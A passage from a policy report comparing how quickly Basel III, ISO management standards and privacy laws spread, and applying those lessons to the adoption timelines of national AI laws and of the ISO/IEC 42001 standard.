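| Risk-based capital, any version | Capital in proportion to the riskiness of a bank's assets | 100 |
| Risk-based capital, Basel III version | More capital, of better quality | 60 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals | 54 |
| Leverage ratio | Capital of at least 3 per cent of total exposures, however safe they are | 16 |
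| Net stable funding ratio | Enough long-term funding to support long-term lending | 15 |
| Large exposures standard of 2014 | A limit on lending to any one borrower or connected group | 14 |

The figure of 60 depends on how the survey defined adoption. Hohl and colleagues counted a country as having adopted Basel III if it had the Basel III definition of capital, the new minimum ratios, and at least two of the methods for measuring credit, market and operational risk. A country could qualify without the leverage ratio or either of the funding and liquidity rules. Only 14 of the 60 had the leverage ratio, and only 14 had the net stable funding ratio, so a definition that required all the main parts of Basel III would have counted at most 14 countries.

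Of the 60 jurisdictions that had reached Basel III, 31 were in Europe. In 23 of the 33 European countries surveyed, the rules came through EU legislation. Twenty of these were EU members, and the EU itself sits on the Basel Committee, so they were not outsiders in the same way as Ghana or Bolivia. Outside Europe, 29 of 67 jurisdictions had reached Basel III. In the Middle East, nine of eleven had, which Hohl and colleagues connect with the region's several financial centres. In the Americas, 16 of 23 were still on Basel I.

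Global Solutions Initiative's *Mind the Gap* reports that 81 of 100 non-members surveyed in 2015 were implementing parts of Basel III or preparing to. In a survey three years later, only 60 met the stricter test. The two surveys may not have covered the same places, but the drop suggests that trackers that count plans as adoptions can overstate how far rules have spread.

*Mind the Gap* also examines why poorer countries adopt these rules, using case studies of eleven low- and lower-middle-income countries. Most of the reasons it gives concern reputation. Politicians in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya wanted to attract foreign investors and build financial hubs. Large Nigerian banks wanted to reassure regulators in countries where they planned to open branches, while Nigeria's own regulators feared that a rapid upgrade would endanger weaker local banks. Vietnam's regulators wanted a common language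 with the supervisors of foreign banks. In West Africa's monetary union, the regional regulator pressed ahead with encouragement from the IMF and peer regulators, although local banks had little interest.

These countries benefited mainly from being seen to use the current standard, so they had good reason to adopt the parts that were easiest to put in place. Most already required more capital than Basel III does, so the main difficulty was the rules' complexity. For example, Basel II's standard approach to credit risk relies on credit ratings, but in many of these countries the rating agencies cover only the largest companies.

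Hohl and colleagues found that 97 of the 100 jurisdictions they studied had modified the Basel capital rules for some or all of their banks. Some changes made the rules stricter, and 18 of the 60 Basel III countries set higher minimum capital ratios than the Basel Committee asks for. But small banks often got simpler rules or exemptions, and 26 of the 30 Basel I countries had no capital charge for market risk, meaning losses on traded assets.

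### The members' own delay

Members of the Committee were also late, even though they help write the rules and promise to apply them. The Committee published the last parts of Basel III in December 2017 and January 2019. The original start date was 2022, but in March 2020 the members' central bank governors and heads of supervision moved it to 1 January 2023. By 30 September 2025, about a third of member jurisdictions had all the revised standards fully in place, according to Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. Seven had not drafted rules for at least one standard, and neither Turkey nor India had any of the revised rules in full effect.

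The Basel Committee (2025) reported higher figures for individual parts of Basel III on the same date. The revised rules for credit risk and operational risk were in effect in about 80 per cent of member jurisdictions, as was the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. The new market risk rules were in effect in nearly 40 per cent. The share of members that had "implemented Basel III" in September 2025 therefore depends on whether the test is all of the rules, which a third had in effect, or only some of them.

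Members also misjudged their own progress on Basel III. In mid-2024 they expected about two-thirds of jurisdictions to have all or most of the standards by the end of that year and the rest to follow in 2025, according to riskcompliance.biz's *Basel III implementation and update on cryptoasset standard* (2024). The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reports that in March 2026 about 75 per cent had implemented the standards or would do so "shortly".

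The United States is the most important latecomer. Its draft rules contained no compliance date in May 2026, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) warned in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that banks' risk teams would struggle to get the resources to start work. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. That was almost nine years after the Basel Committee published most of them and nearly four years after they were due.

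These delays make the outsiders look less slow. A non-member that waited until 2026 to adopt the final parts of Basel III would have kept pace with one of the Committee's most influential members. The delays also show that membership alone does not guarantee quick adoption, which fits the AI convention's early record among the Latin American countries that negotiated it.

### Management-system certificates

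ISO 9001, first published in 1987, sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures an organisation uses to keep its products and services consistent. ISO 14001, first published in 1996, does the same for environmental management. Governments rarely make either compulsory. An organisation hires an auditor, and if it passes, it receives a certificate to show its customers. Researchers therefore usually measure the spread of these standards by counting certificates, or countries with at least one.

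The ISO 9000 standards took about 16 years to reach 152 countries, where more than 560,000 sites held certificates by December 2003. Privacy laws did not reach 152 countries until 2021 or early 2022, some 48 years after Sweden passed its law. The comparison favours ISO 9000, because one certified factory is enough for a country to count, while a privacy law needs a parliamentary majority and covers thousands of organisations. But certification also spread widely within countries. ISO (2013) counted 1,504,213 certificates in 191 countries at the end of 2012 for its seven management-system standards together.

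ISO 9000 seems to have spread abroad through supply chains. According to *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, by Charles Corbett, European firms were the first to seek certification in large numbers, then required it of their suppliers, including those in other countries. Once some exporters in a country had certificates, firms that did not export directly to Europe began to get them as well.

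Two studies of trade ties support this account. Guler, Guillén and MacPherson (2002), in *Global competition, institutions, and the diffusion of organizational practices*, tracked certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. Countries with more foreign investment, higher government spending and greater wealth had more certificates. Countries that traded heavily with each other, or that traded in similar products, tended to have similar numbers. The first pattern is consistent with pressure from customers, and the second with competition, since a firm may lose orders to a certified rival. In a 2006 study of ISO 14001 covering 108 countries over seven years, the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski found that trade encouraged certification only when a country's main export markets had adopted the standard.

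The newest totals are large but hard to compare with earlier ones. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), an infographic from a certification company, gives these numbers of valid certificates:

| Standard | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | 916,842 | 837,978 | 1,474,118 |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | 348,218 | 300,410 | 676,232 |

The reported number of ISO 9001 certificates fell by 9 per cent in three years and then rose by 76 per cent in one, but the actual number did not change this way. The survey depends on certification bodies to report their numbers, so a change in who reports can hide the real trend. China accounts for 44 per cent of the 2024 total for ISO 9001 and 56 per cent for ISO 14001, so a gap in its reporting would greatly change the world totals. India has more than three times as many ISO 9001 certificates as the United States, an example of how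 exporters can take up a standard faster than some of the countries that helped write it. (The 2020 figures come from ISO.)

### What went with speed

| | Data privacy laws | Basel III outside the Committee | ISO 9001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | Legislature | Bank regulator | Individual organisation |
| Recorded reach | 172 countries in 52 years | 60 of 100 jurisdictions in about 7 years, most with only part of the package | 152 countries in about 16 years |
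| Main reward | Data flows with Europe | Confidence of investors and foreign regulators | Contracts with buyers |
| External review | None for most countries | Peer review for members only | An auditor for every certificate |

Market reward has the clearest link with speed. An ISO certificate can win a firm a contract within months, and the firm does not have to wait for its government. Under a privacy law, companies pay to comply first, and any reward goes to the country as a whole, through easier data transfers that may never come. Reward cannot be the whole explanation, because countries have kept passing GDPR-style laws even though the EU has recognised few of them as adequate. But it helps explain why a voluntary standard reached 152 countries about three times as fast as laws did.

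Simpler rules also spread more readily, though the evidence for this is more mixed. In the 2018 survey, 96 of the 100 jurisdictions used a standardised method with fixed weights for credit risk, and only 34 allowed banks to use their own models. Twenty-five of those 34 were in Europe. Among the Committee's members too, the complex market risk rules are in effect in half as many jurisdictions as the credit risk rules.

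The leverage ratio is one of the simplest rules in Basel III, and *Mind the Gap* lists it among the more popular parts, based on the 2015 survey. In 2018, however, only 16 non-members had it, while 54 had the more complicated liquidity coverage ratio. One possible reason is that it would have changed little. If a bank with assets of 100 and an average risk weight of 80 per cent must hold capital worth 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, it needs 6.4 in capital, so a leverage ratio of 3 per cent adds nothing. The ratio becomes the tighter rule only when the average weight falls below 37.5 per cent, because 37.5 per cent of 8 per cent is 3 per cent. Banks that mostly make ordinary business loans are usually well above that. A regulator with few staff may reasonably leave out a rule that would rarely require banks to hold more capital.

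External review seems to improve how fully countries adopt rules more than how quickly they adopt them. The Basel Committee publishes a dashboard of each member's progress and sends assessors to compare national rules with the agreed text. They had examined every member's risk-based capital rules by 2016. Members still missed the 2023 deadline, and the assessments of the newest rules will run until 2030. The assessors can report gaps but cannot penalise them, whereas a financial blacklist can cut a country off from foreign banks.

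Review works differently for ISO standards because the reward for adopting them depends on it. The ISO survey counts certificates from bodies that an accreditation organisation has checked, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021). A buyer in Germany can trust a certificate from a supplier in Vietnam without visiting the factory, which is why the supplier gets one. The three cases differ in too many ways to separate the effect of review from the effect of the reward. All three are also successes, and rules that hardly spread leave few adopters to study, so the record probably makes rules seem to spread faster than they usually do.

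### How closely each case resembles AI

Privacy law is the nearest match for a broad AI statute such as the EU's, because both apply across the economy, rely on a national regulator and have a prominent European model. The early decades are the least useful for comparison, since few governments in the 1970s had reason to worry about computerised records, whereas nearly every government has had to think about AI since 2022. The 2010s, when about six countries a year passed their first privacy law, are a better guide than the 52-year average. Privacy laws are a weaker guide to duties on the developers of the largest AI models, because they regulate local shops, hospitals and ministries, which every country has.

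Bank capital rules are closer to the rules for those developers, because a small group drafts both, the subject is technical, and a failure in one country can hurt others. The Committee issued Basel II 16 years after Basel I and began Basel III about six years later, but in 2018 many countries outside the Committee were still using Basel I. AI changes much faster than banking, so its rules will probably need revision more often. A country that takes eight years to adopt a testing rule may end up with tests designed for models no longer in use.

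ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, can be compared directly with ISO 9001 because they belong to the same family. The best guide to its prospects may be ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, since it also concerns computer systems. ISO/IEC 27001 dates from 2005 and had 96,709 certificates in 2024, about one for every fifteen of ISO 9001's. Certification to 42001 could spread quickly if large buyers of AI begin to ask for it, as European manufacturers did with ISO 9001. But auditors check only whether an organisation has procedures and follows them. A developer could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model, so a rapid rise in certificates would be weak evidence that safety requirements had spread.

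## How fast AI laws have spread so far

The EU published the final text of its AI Act on 12 July 2024, so there is less than two and a half years of evidence on how quickly other countries follow it. Since then, at least five governments outside the EU have enacted a comprehensive AI law, meaning one that covers AI across the economy rather than a single sector or use. The lags below run from the EU's publication date and are rounded to the nearest month.

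| | First draft | Enacted | In force | Months to enactment | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | First bills in 2020 | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 6 | 18 |
| Japan | February 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 1 September 2025 (part in June) | 11 | 14 |
| Kazakhstan | By May 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 18 January 2026 | 16 | 18 |
| Vietnam | Autumn 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 17 | 20 |
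| Taiwan | July 2024 | 23 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 17 | 18 |

The ranking depends on which stage is measured. South Korea enacted its law four months before Japan but gave companies a year to prepare, so Japan's law took effect first. The time to entry into force varies much less than the time to enactment, ranging from 14 to 20 months, and four of the five laws took effect within seven weeks of each other in early 2026. First enforcement, the last stage, is further off, and South Korea's science ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

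Counting from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 adds 39 months to every figure. The five then look much slower, with enactment taking between 45 and 56 months.

The laws also differ greatly in how much they require. Simpson, in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, calls Japan's "a light touch regulation" that encourages companies to cooperate with the government. Taiwan's mostly sets principles for public bodies. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including Japan and Taiwan but not Vietnam or Kazakhstan, and found that only the EU and South Korea had economy-wide, binding duties in force for providers of general-purpose models. Counting only laws with strict requirements would therefore remove at least Japan's and Taiwan's from the five in the table.

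### Vietnam's timetable

Vietnam went from a published draft to a finished law in a few months. Its National Assembly passed Law 134/2025/QH15 on 10 December 2025, to take effect 81 days later, on 1 March 2026. The government already had a chapter on AI to start from, in a law on the digital technology industry passed that June. The new law made Vietnam the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI framework.

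On 27 February 2026, two days before the law was due to take effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association called for an 18-month moratorium. The trade body, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, argued that companies needed more time to comply. The law took effect on 1 March anyway, as Kashyap (2026) recounts in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*.

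Vietnam had already built some delay into its AI law. Systems in use before 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, and those in healthcare, education and finance have 18. New systems get no extra time.

| Date | What starts to apply | Months after the EU's publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | The law, for new systems | 20 |
| 1 March 2027 | Duties for most existing systems | 32 |
| 1 September 2027 | Duties for existing systems in healthcare, education and finance | 38 |

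An 18-month moratorium would also have ended on 1 September 2027. If it had postponed every duty until then, a hospital's existing diagnostic system would have gained no extra time, and an existing system in another sector would have gained six months. The main beneficiaries would have been companies planning to launch new products in 2026 and 2027. Many of these companies are foreign, and the law requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to keep a local contact point and, for some systems, a representative or office in the country.

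Vietnam's adoption lag can therefore be 17, 20, 32 or 38 months, depending on the purpose. The 17-month figure is the right one for forecasting legislative speed, and the 38-month figure for working out when a Vietnamese bank's existing credit-scoring system must meet the rules.

The longest grace period goes to the sectors where a faulty system could do some of the most harm. Replacing a system in these sectors is also slow and disruptive, which is a reasonable argument for giving them time. Kashyap accepts such transitions but argues that institutions should use them to get test results from their suppliers and to check the systems themselves on local data. He also points out that a deferral postpones only the AI-specific duties, so banks and hospitals must still obey consumer protection law, data protection law and their licence conditions.

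Other countries may find Vietnam's pace hard to match. Vietnam has one legislative chamber and one ruling party, so a government bill faces few of the obstacles that have held up AI laws elsewhere.

### Bills that have not finished

Six other governments began work on AI rules but had not completed it when last checked.

| | Text | Last confirmed position | Months since the EU's publication |
|---|---|---|---|
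| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023 | In the Chamber of Deputies, 5 November 2026 | 28 |
| Malaysia | AI Governance Bill | Not yet in parliament, 5 October 2026 | 27 |
| Kenya | AI Bill of 2026 | Not enacted, 30 July 2026 | 25 |
| Nigeria | Digital Economy Bill of 2025 | Not enacted, 30 July 2026 | 25 |
| South Africa | Draft national AI policy | Withdrawn in April 2026, with nothing in its place by 30 July | 25 |
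| Chile | Merged bills of 2023 and 2024 | In a Senate committee, 15 June 2026 | 23 |

Brazil came closest. Its Senate unanimously approved an AI bill on 10 December 2024, five months after the EU published its Act. If the Chamber of Deputies had passed the bill at once, Brazil would have been as quick as South Korea. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, and the deputy responsible for the bill agreed on a plenary vote for 27 May 2026, but no vote took place that day. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

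In June, Motta said that Brazil's Chamber was still writing its version of the bill and wanted to talk to the Senate before moving ahead (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). On 1 October, the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). It was still in the Chamber on 5 November, and it included a plan to make AI developers pay copyright holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). Because the bill covers copyright as well as safety, more groups have a reason to fight over it.

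Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains that if the Chamber of Deputies changes the AI bill significantly, it must go back to the Senate. Brazilian law also lets only the executive propose new administrative structures, so the government had to send Congress a separate bill in December 2025 to create the system that would supervise AI. Congress has to combine the two bills.

Brazil's regulators have issued AI rules without waiting for a comprehensive statute. The telecommunications agency added eight binding AI principles to its rules in April 2025, ten months after the EU published its AI Act. The federal medical council adopted detailed rules for AI in medicine in February 2026, which took effect in August. A tracker that counts only comprehensive statutes would miss both sets of rules.

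Chile's bill has moved even more slowly. President Gabriel Boric's government introduced a bill in May 2024. The Chamber of Deputies merged it with an earlier parliamentary bill (CADE, *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*), approved the result and sent it to the Senate. A Senate committee discussed the bill on 15 June 2026 and agreed to continue at a later session, according to *Movimientos de proyectos relevantes* (2026), a bulletin from CNC, the national chamber of commerce, which lists no date for that session. Chile had changed presidents in March 2026. Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026), in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, judge that the bill now has low political viability.

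Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in Schwab and colleagues' sample, but neither had passed them by the end of July 2026. South Africa is further behind. It withdrew a draft policy rather than a bill, so even if it replaced the policy quickly, it would still have to write the legislation.

All four countries with a bill before parliament (Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria) have a directly elected president and two legislative chambers. Of the five that have enacted a law, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam have a single chamber, and Japan's law was a cabinet bill that took three months. Nine cases are too few to prove anything, but the structure of the legislature seems to predict speed better than enthusiasm for AI rules does. Brazil's bill is still before parliament even though its Senate was enthusiastic about such rules.

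### Why the enacted laws understate the wait

Among the five governments that enacted a law, the median lag was 16 months. This understates the typical wait because it excludes governments still working on their rules.

With the six unfinished cases included, the median lag cannot yet be calculated, because the median of eleven governments is the sixth to enact and only five have done so. The median will be more than 23 months, which is how long Chile, which had the shortest wait among the unfinished cases, had gone without a law when last checked. It could be 30 months or five years. If South Africa or Chile never passes a law, its lag will have no end.

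These eleven are a favourable sample, because all of them had at least started on a law. Four of the five governments with a law are among the 166 UN members that had no vote on the EU's Act. Even if the first table missed ten more countries with laws, over nine in ten of the 166 would still have no comprehensive law.

Gutiérrez and Hurtado's database of AI rules in Latin America and the Caribbean is more useful than most trackers for measuring how fast AI laws have spread, because it includes proposals that failed. On 3 July 2026, it held 716 binding rules and proposals from 23 countries and territories.

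| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In progress | 423 | 59.1% |
| Shelved | 165 | 23.0% |
| Approved | 113 | 15.8% |
| Other | 15 | 2.1% |

Of the 716 AI laws and bills, 113 have passed, or about one in six, and 165 have failed. The rest are undecided. Most of the 716 are narrow measures, such as a change to the criminal code, and only 109 are general AI laws or bills. Narrow measures are probably easier to pass, so general ones may pass less often than one in six.

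Five countries account for about 85 per cent of the entries, and Brazil alone has 212. At the webinar on which the report draws, Gutiérrez doubted that legislatures could seriously debate so many bills at once. A long queue of bills may itself delay the adoption of laws.

The most widely quoted count is Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which uses figures from Stanford's AI Index. It includes only laws enacted in G20 countries, so it leaves out Brazil's pending bills, the laws of Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan, and everything in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Because the count is cumulative, it can only go up. That makes it a suitable measure of activity, but it shows little about how long a country takes to pass a law.

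### Laws that began before the EU finished

A lag counted from July 2024 leaves out any work a country did on its own AI law before the EU's text. South Korea's legislators began introducing AI bills in 2020, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. That version lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024, and the new Assembly passed its own version in December. South Korea's lag of six months therefore covers only the last part of more than four years of work.

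The EU may still have influenced South Korea's law. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and South Korea use a capability threshold to bring general-purpose models within their rules. Korean legislators were unlikely to have thought of such a threshold in 2020, and the version that passed probably drew on ideas under discussion in Brussels and Washington in 2023.

Brazil started even earlier. When a committee of the Senado Federal, the upper house, took up Bill 2338 of 2023, it also had nine other AI bills to consider. Three of them dated from 2019 and 2020, before the Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act. Brazil's first attempts to legislate on AI were therefore not a response to the Commission's proposal, though the 2023 bill's sorting of systems by risk came after the EU had published a model for it.

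Chile's case is much closer to copying. The OECD's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026) dates its first bill to April 2023, two years after the Commission's proposal. The bill's sponsors wrote that they had based it on the European regulation, which they said the EU had adopted in 2021. The EU had only a proposal in 2021, and negotiators were still changing it. The Chilean government's own version then borrowed much of the structure of the EU's Act. Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024), the courts' opinion on the bill, dates the start of its passage to 7 May 2024. The EU published its final text two months later, so Chile's draft has a lag of minus two months on the measure in the first table.

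Chile was early to draft an AI law based on foreign rules but has not yet enacted it, while Vietnam and Kazakhstan started later and have enacted theirs. An early draft shows that a country is paying attention, but it has been a poor predictor of early enactment.

Peru enacted a short law promoting AI in July 2023, a year before the EU published its AI Act, but the law set out principles without concrete duties. The duties came in a regulation of September 2025, 14 months after the EU's publication. The regulation sorts systems into three levels of risk, which Gutiérrez and Hurtado call a simplified variant of the European scheme. Its first draft, from May 2024, covered only the public sector, and its second, from November 2024, covered everyone. The EU published its Act between the two drafts and may have influenced the change, though Peruvian officials may have had reasons of their own.

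Peru was the first country in Latin America to enact an AI law. The regulation implementing it took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as South Korea's law, and its duties phase in between September 2026 and September 2030. Some organisations' deadlines fall seven years after the law was enacted.

The most informative start date for studying how laws spread is often the date when a recognisably foreign feature first appears in a national draft. Finding it takes more work than looking up the date of a law, because someone has to compare successive versions, but it avoids crediting the EU with laws that countries were already preparing.

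### When the original is late

The EU has since delayed part of its own Act. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 because the technical standards companies need in order to show compliance were not ready. The delay, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

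The usual way of measuring lag does not work well for the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act, because two countries with no vote on the text will have applied their versions before the EU applies the original. Vietnam's rules for new high-risk systems have applied since 1 March 2026, 21 months before the EU's equivalent, and South Korea's rules for "high-impact" AI started even earlier. Even Vietnam's latest deadline, for existing systems in hospitals, schools and banks, falls three months before the EU's first one. Companies that expected to prepare for Europe first and reuse the work elsewhere will have to prepare for the other countries first.

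It is harder to establish whether the delay also made other governments slow down. Strong evidence would be a government that moved a date after November 2025 and gave the EU as its reason. Vietnam had the best opportunity to do so. Its National Assembly voted exactly three weeks after the Commission proposed its postponement. Just over three months after the proposal, industry asked Vietnam for 18 more months, close to the 16 months that the Commission wanted for stand-alone systems. Vietnam kept its date. Taiwan also went ahead, passing its law five weeks after the Commission's proposal.

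But those laws were nearly finished, and governments rarely abandon a bill in its last weeks. Countries at an earlier stage had more room to react. TozziniFreire lists three causes of the delay in Brazil, and the EU's postponement is not one of them. Kenya's bill dates from 2026, so its drafters went ahead while Europe was pulling back. Peru set its long phase-in period two months before the Commission's proposal. Malaysia's digital minister told parliament in October 2026 that the government would introduce its bill early in 2027, and Indonesia had two presidential regulations on AI awaiting signature in September. Both countries are moving slowly, but neither has postponed a firm date.

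The Latin American data contain one sign of a slowdown. Governments and legislators there started 156 AI measures in 2023, 216 in 2024 and 206 in 2025, but only 26 in the first half of 2026, about a quarter of the previous year's pace. Gutiérrez described the wave as one that had not subsided, and he may be right if the database does not yet include many recent bills, since early totals for privacy laws also ran low. Other possible causes are elections in several countries and the 423 proposals already pending. The EU's delay also fits the timing, but the timing does not distinguish it from the other explanations.

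Simpson saw a wider trend towards tempering AI rules in the name of competition and innovation, at a time when the EU was only considering a pause. If governments share a worry about competition and innovation, that worry could explain both the EU's delay and other countries' hesitation, without either causing the other. The American position also fits this explanation. Senado Notícias observed that AI regulation was not up for discussion when the US and Chinese presidents met in late September 2026, while Brazil's Congress was still debating its bill.

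The postponement could still affect countries that have not begun drafting AI laws. Lobbyists there can now cite it as an official precedent for delaying the most expensive duties. These countries also have a practical reason to wait, because a law modelled on the EU's high-risk rules depends on standards that Europe itself lacks. A table of dates would not show this effect, because it cannot include bills that nobody introduces.

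## From the published text to a usable national rule

A country can adopt a technical standard without asking its parliament. Its national standards body, which represents it in ISO or IEC, issues the text under a national number, and auditors can then certify local firms against it. Japan, Colombia and Slovenia each took between 20 and 22 months to issue a national version of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard of December 2023, even though this route should be faster than passing laws like the AI bills that stalled in Brazil and Chile. All five governments with comprehensive AI laws took less time than that to enact them after the EU published its own, although they had often started earlier.

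### One standard's path into Vietnam

Vietnam is nearly a non-drafting state for this standard. In late 2024 it held none of the posts that steer SC 42, and full ISO membership by itself gives it a vote only on the late drafts.

Before a country can adopt a standard, it needs the right to use the text. ISO and IEC hold the copyright, and the notice in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the edition that Slovenia issued, forbids posting the standard even on an internal network without written permission. A ministry or university would also need permission to translate it. The national standards body is usually the ISO member and so has easier access, but it then sells the adopted version. New Zealand's version costs NZ$274.39 before tax for a single-user PDF.

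The next task is to agree on terms. ISO/IEC 42001 takes most of its AI vocabulary from another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, so a country that translates only the management standard leaves its readers without those definitions. Vietnam started with the vocabulary, adopting it as a national standard "fully equivalent" to the original. According to *Information technology* (2023), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, a state software institute drafted it, the information ministry proposed it, the standards directorate appraised it and the science ministry issued it. A delay at any of the four bodies can hold up a text.

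BAVUTEX's *Sẽ xây dựng 17 tiêu chuẩn quốc gia* (2024), an article on a provincial government website, reported that in October 2024 the Vietnamese government planned 17 national AI standards for 2024 and 2025. The national catalogue, VSQI's *Tra cứu Tiêu chuẩn*, now lists TCVN ISO/IEC 42001:2025. It gives only the year, so the lag after ISO published the original is between 12 and 24 months. That is quick for Vietnam. Its listed version of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, dates from 2019 and carries the title of ISO's 2013 edition, which ISO replaced in 2022.

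Before a national standards body issues a text, a committee of local experts normally reviews it. In countries that follow the international committee closely, this is a national mirror committee, whose members comment on each international draft and so know the standard before it is final. However, a mirror committee can have few active members. *Overview of LITD 30*, from India's standards body, BIS, lists SC 42's projects and the Indian experts assigned to each. Of the first 39 entries, 15 include volunteers whose contribution has "no further update", and only 12 name anyone as contributing. One man accounts for five of those 12. India is one of the more active members of SC 42, with five proposals of its own on the list, so smaller countries probably have more trouble getting experts to contribute.

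Public comment comes next. European standards bodies hold an enquiry on every standard before they adopt it, but they keep the drafts confidential until the enquiry opens. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) directs readers who want details to their national standards body. When a country plans to copy a standard exactly, commenters can do little except support or oppose it, because changing any requirement would make the copy inexact.

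Issuing the standard is the quickest step. According to Slovenia's catalogue, this final stage began on 8 October 2025 and ended on 13 October. Almost all of Slovenia's 22 months had passed before it began.

After a country publishes a national text, firms still need someone to audit them against it. In a certification system, an accreditation body checks the certifiers, and the certifiers check the firms. According to ISMS-AC (2026), the Japanese accreditation body for these systems, ISO/IEC 17011 applies to the accreditation body, ISO/IEC 42006 to the certifiers and ISO/IEC 42001 to the firms. ISO and IEC issued 42006 only in 2025, at least a year after 42001. Until then, certifiers had the general rules for auditing any management system, ISO/IEC 17021-1, but no international requirements specific to AI. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* explains that 42006 adds those requirements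 so that certifiers can show their audits are competent and consistent.

Vietnam's catalogue listed 42001 among its newest ISO/IEC adoptions, but not 42006. A local company already advertises certification to 42001 in GIC's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System Certification*, but the advertisement does not show that an accreditation body has checked the company's auditors for this standard. Vietnamese exporters can also hire a foreign certifier. Even the sales page for Slovenia's edition advertises certifiers with British, French and Norwegian accreditation. A country without its own auditors can therefore still have certified firms, but they will tend to be larger firms with foreign customers.

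### Identical, modified and non-equivalent versions

ISO/IEC Guide 21, the two organisations' rules for national adoption, sorts national versions by how far they depart from the original.

| | What may differ | Effect on lag | Effect on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (IDT) | Language, small editorial changes and added notes that impose no duties | Shortest, since nobody has to negotiate the content | Every requirement survives |
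| Modified (MOD) | Technical content, if the national text marks and explains each change | Longer, since experts must agree on each change | Can rise or fall, and readers can see where |
| Not equivalent (NEQ) | Anything, with no need to mark the changes | Hard to predict | Unknown until someone compares the texts |

The guide does not count a non-equivalent standard as an adoption at all. A tracker that searches for similar titles might count it anyway.

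A firm that meets an identical national version of an international standard also meets the original, and vice versa. This is no longer true if a country modifies the standard. If a country dropped the requirement to assess an AI system's impact on people, a buyer abroad could no longer rely on a local certificate to show that the holder had done such an assessment. World Trade Organization members must also base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, which discourages unexplained departures.

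These pressures seem to have led countries to adopt 42001 without changes. Standards New Zealand's *Information technology* (2025) describes its version as identical to the international one and reproduced from it, and the Identical Adoption of Digital Standards Committee considered it. Slovenia's version is also identical. Countries do modify standards in other fields. For example, New Zealand's catalogue marks a joint energy management standard with Australia as "MOD" (modified).

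Europe made identical adoption compulsory. The European standards body CEN approved 42001 on 13 March 2026 "without any modification", according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The national standards bodies of 34 countries then had until September 2026 to give it national status and withdraw any conflicting standard. The 34 include Serbia, North Macedonia and Türkiye, which are outside the EU. Slovenia had taken 22 months to adopt the text voluntarily, but it published the European version 55 days after CEN's approval. A fixed deadline evidently helps, though this comparison exaggerates its effect because Slovenia already had the same requirements in its catalogue and had held its enquiry before the approval.

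Identical adoption of a voluntary standard copies every duty in the original into a national standard but does not make any of them binding.

### Confirmed dates

The gaps below run from the original's publication to the national version or translation, rounded to the nearest month where the dates allow.

| Original | Version | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, 18 December 2023 | Japan, in Japanese | 20 August 2025 | 20 months |
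| | Colombia | By September 2025 | About 21 months |
| | Slovenia, in English | 12 October 2025 | 22 months |
| | New Zealand, in English | 2025 | 12–24 months |
| | Vietnam | 2025 | 12–24 months |
| | CEN, in English, French and German | 13 March 2026 | 27 months |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 26 January 2023 | Japanese | 1 August 2024 | 18 months |
| | Arabic | By January 2025 | At most 24 months |
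| International AI Safety Report, interim, 17 May 2024 | Summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish | 17 May 2024 | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 29 January 2025 | Summary in the same five languages | 18 February 2025 | 20 days |
| | Full text in Korean | 4 March 2026 | 13 months |

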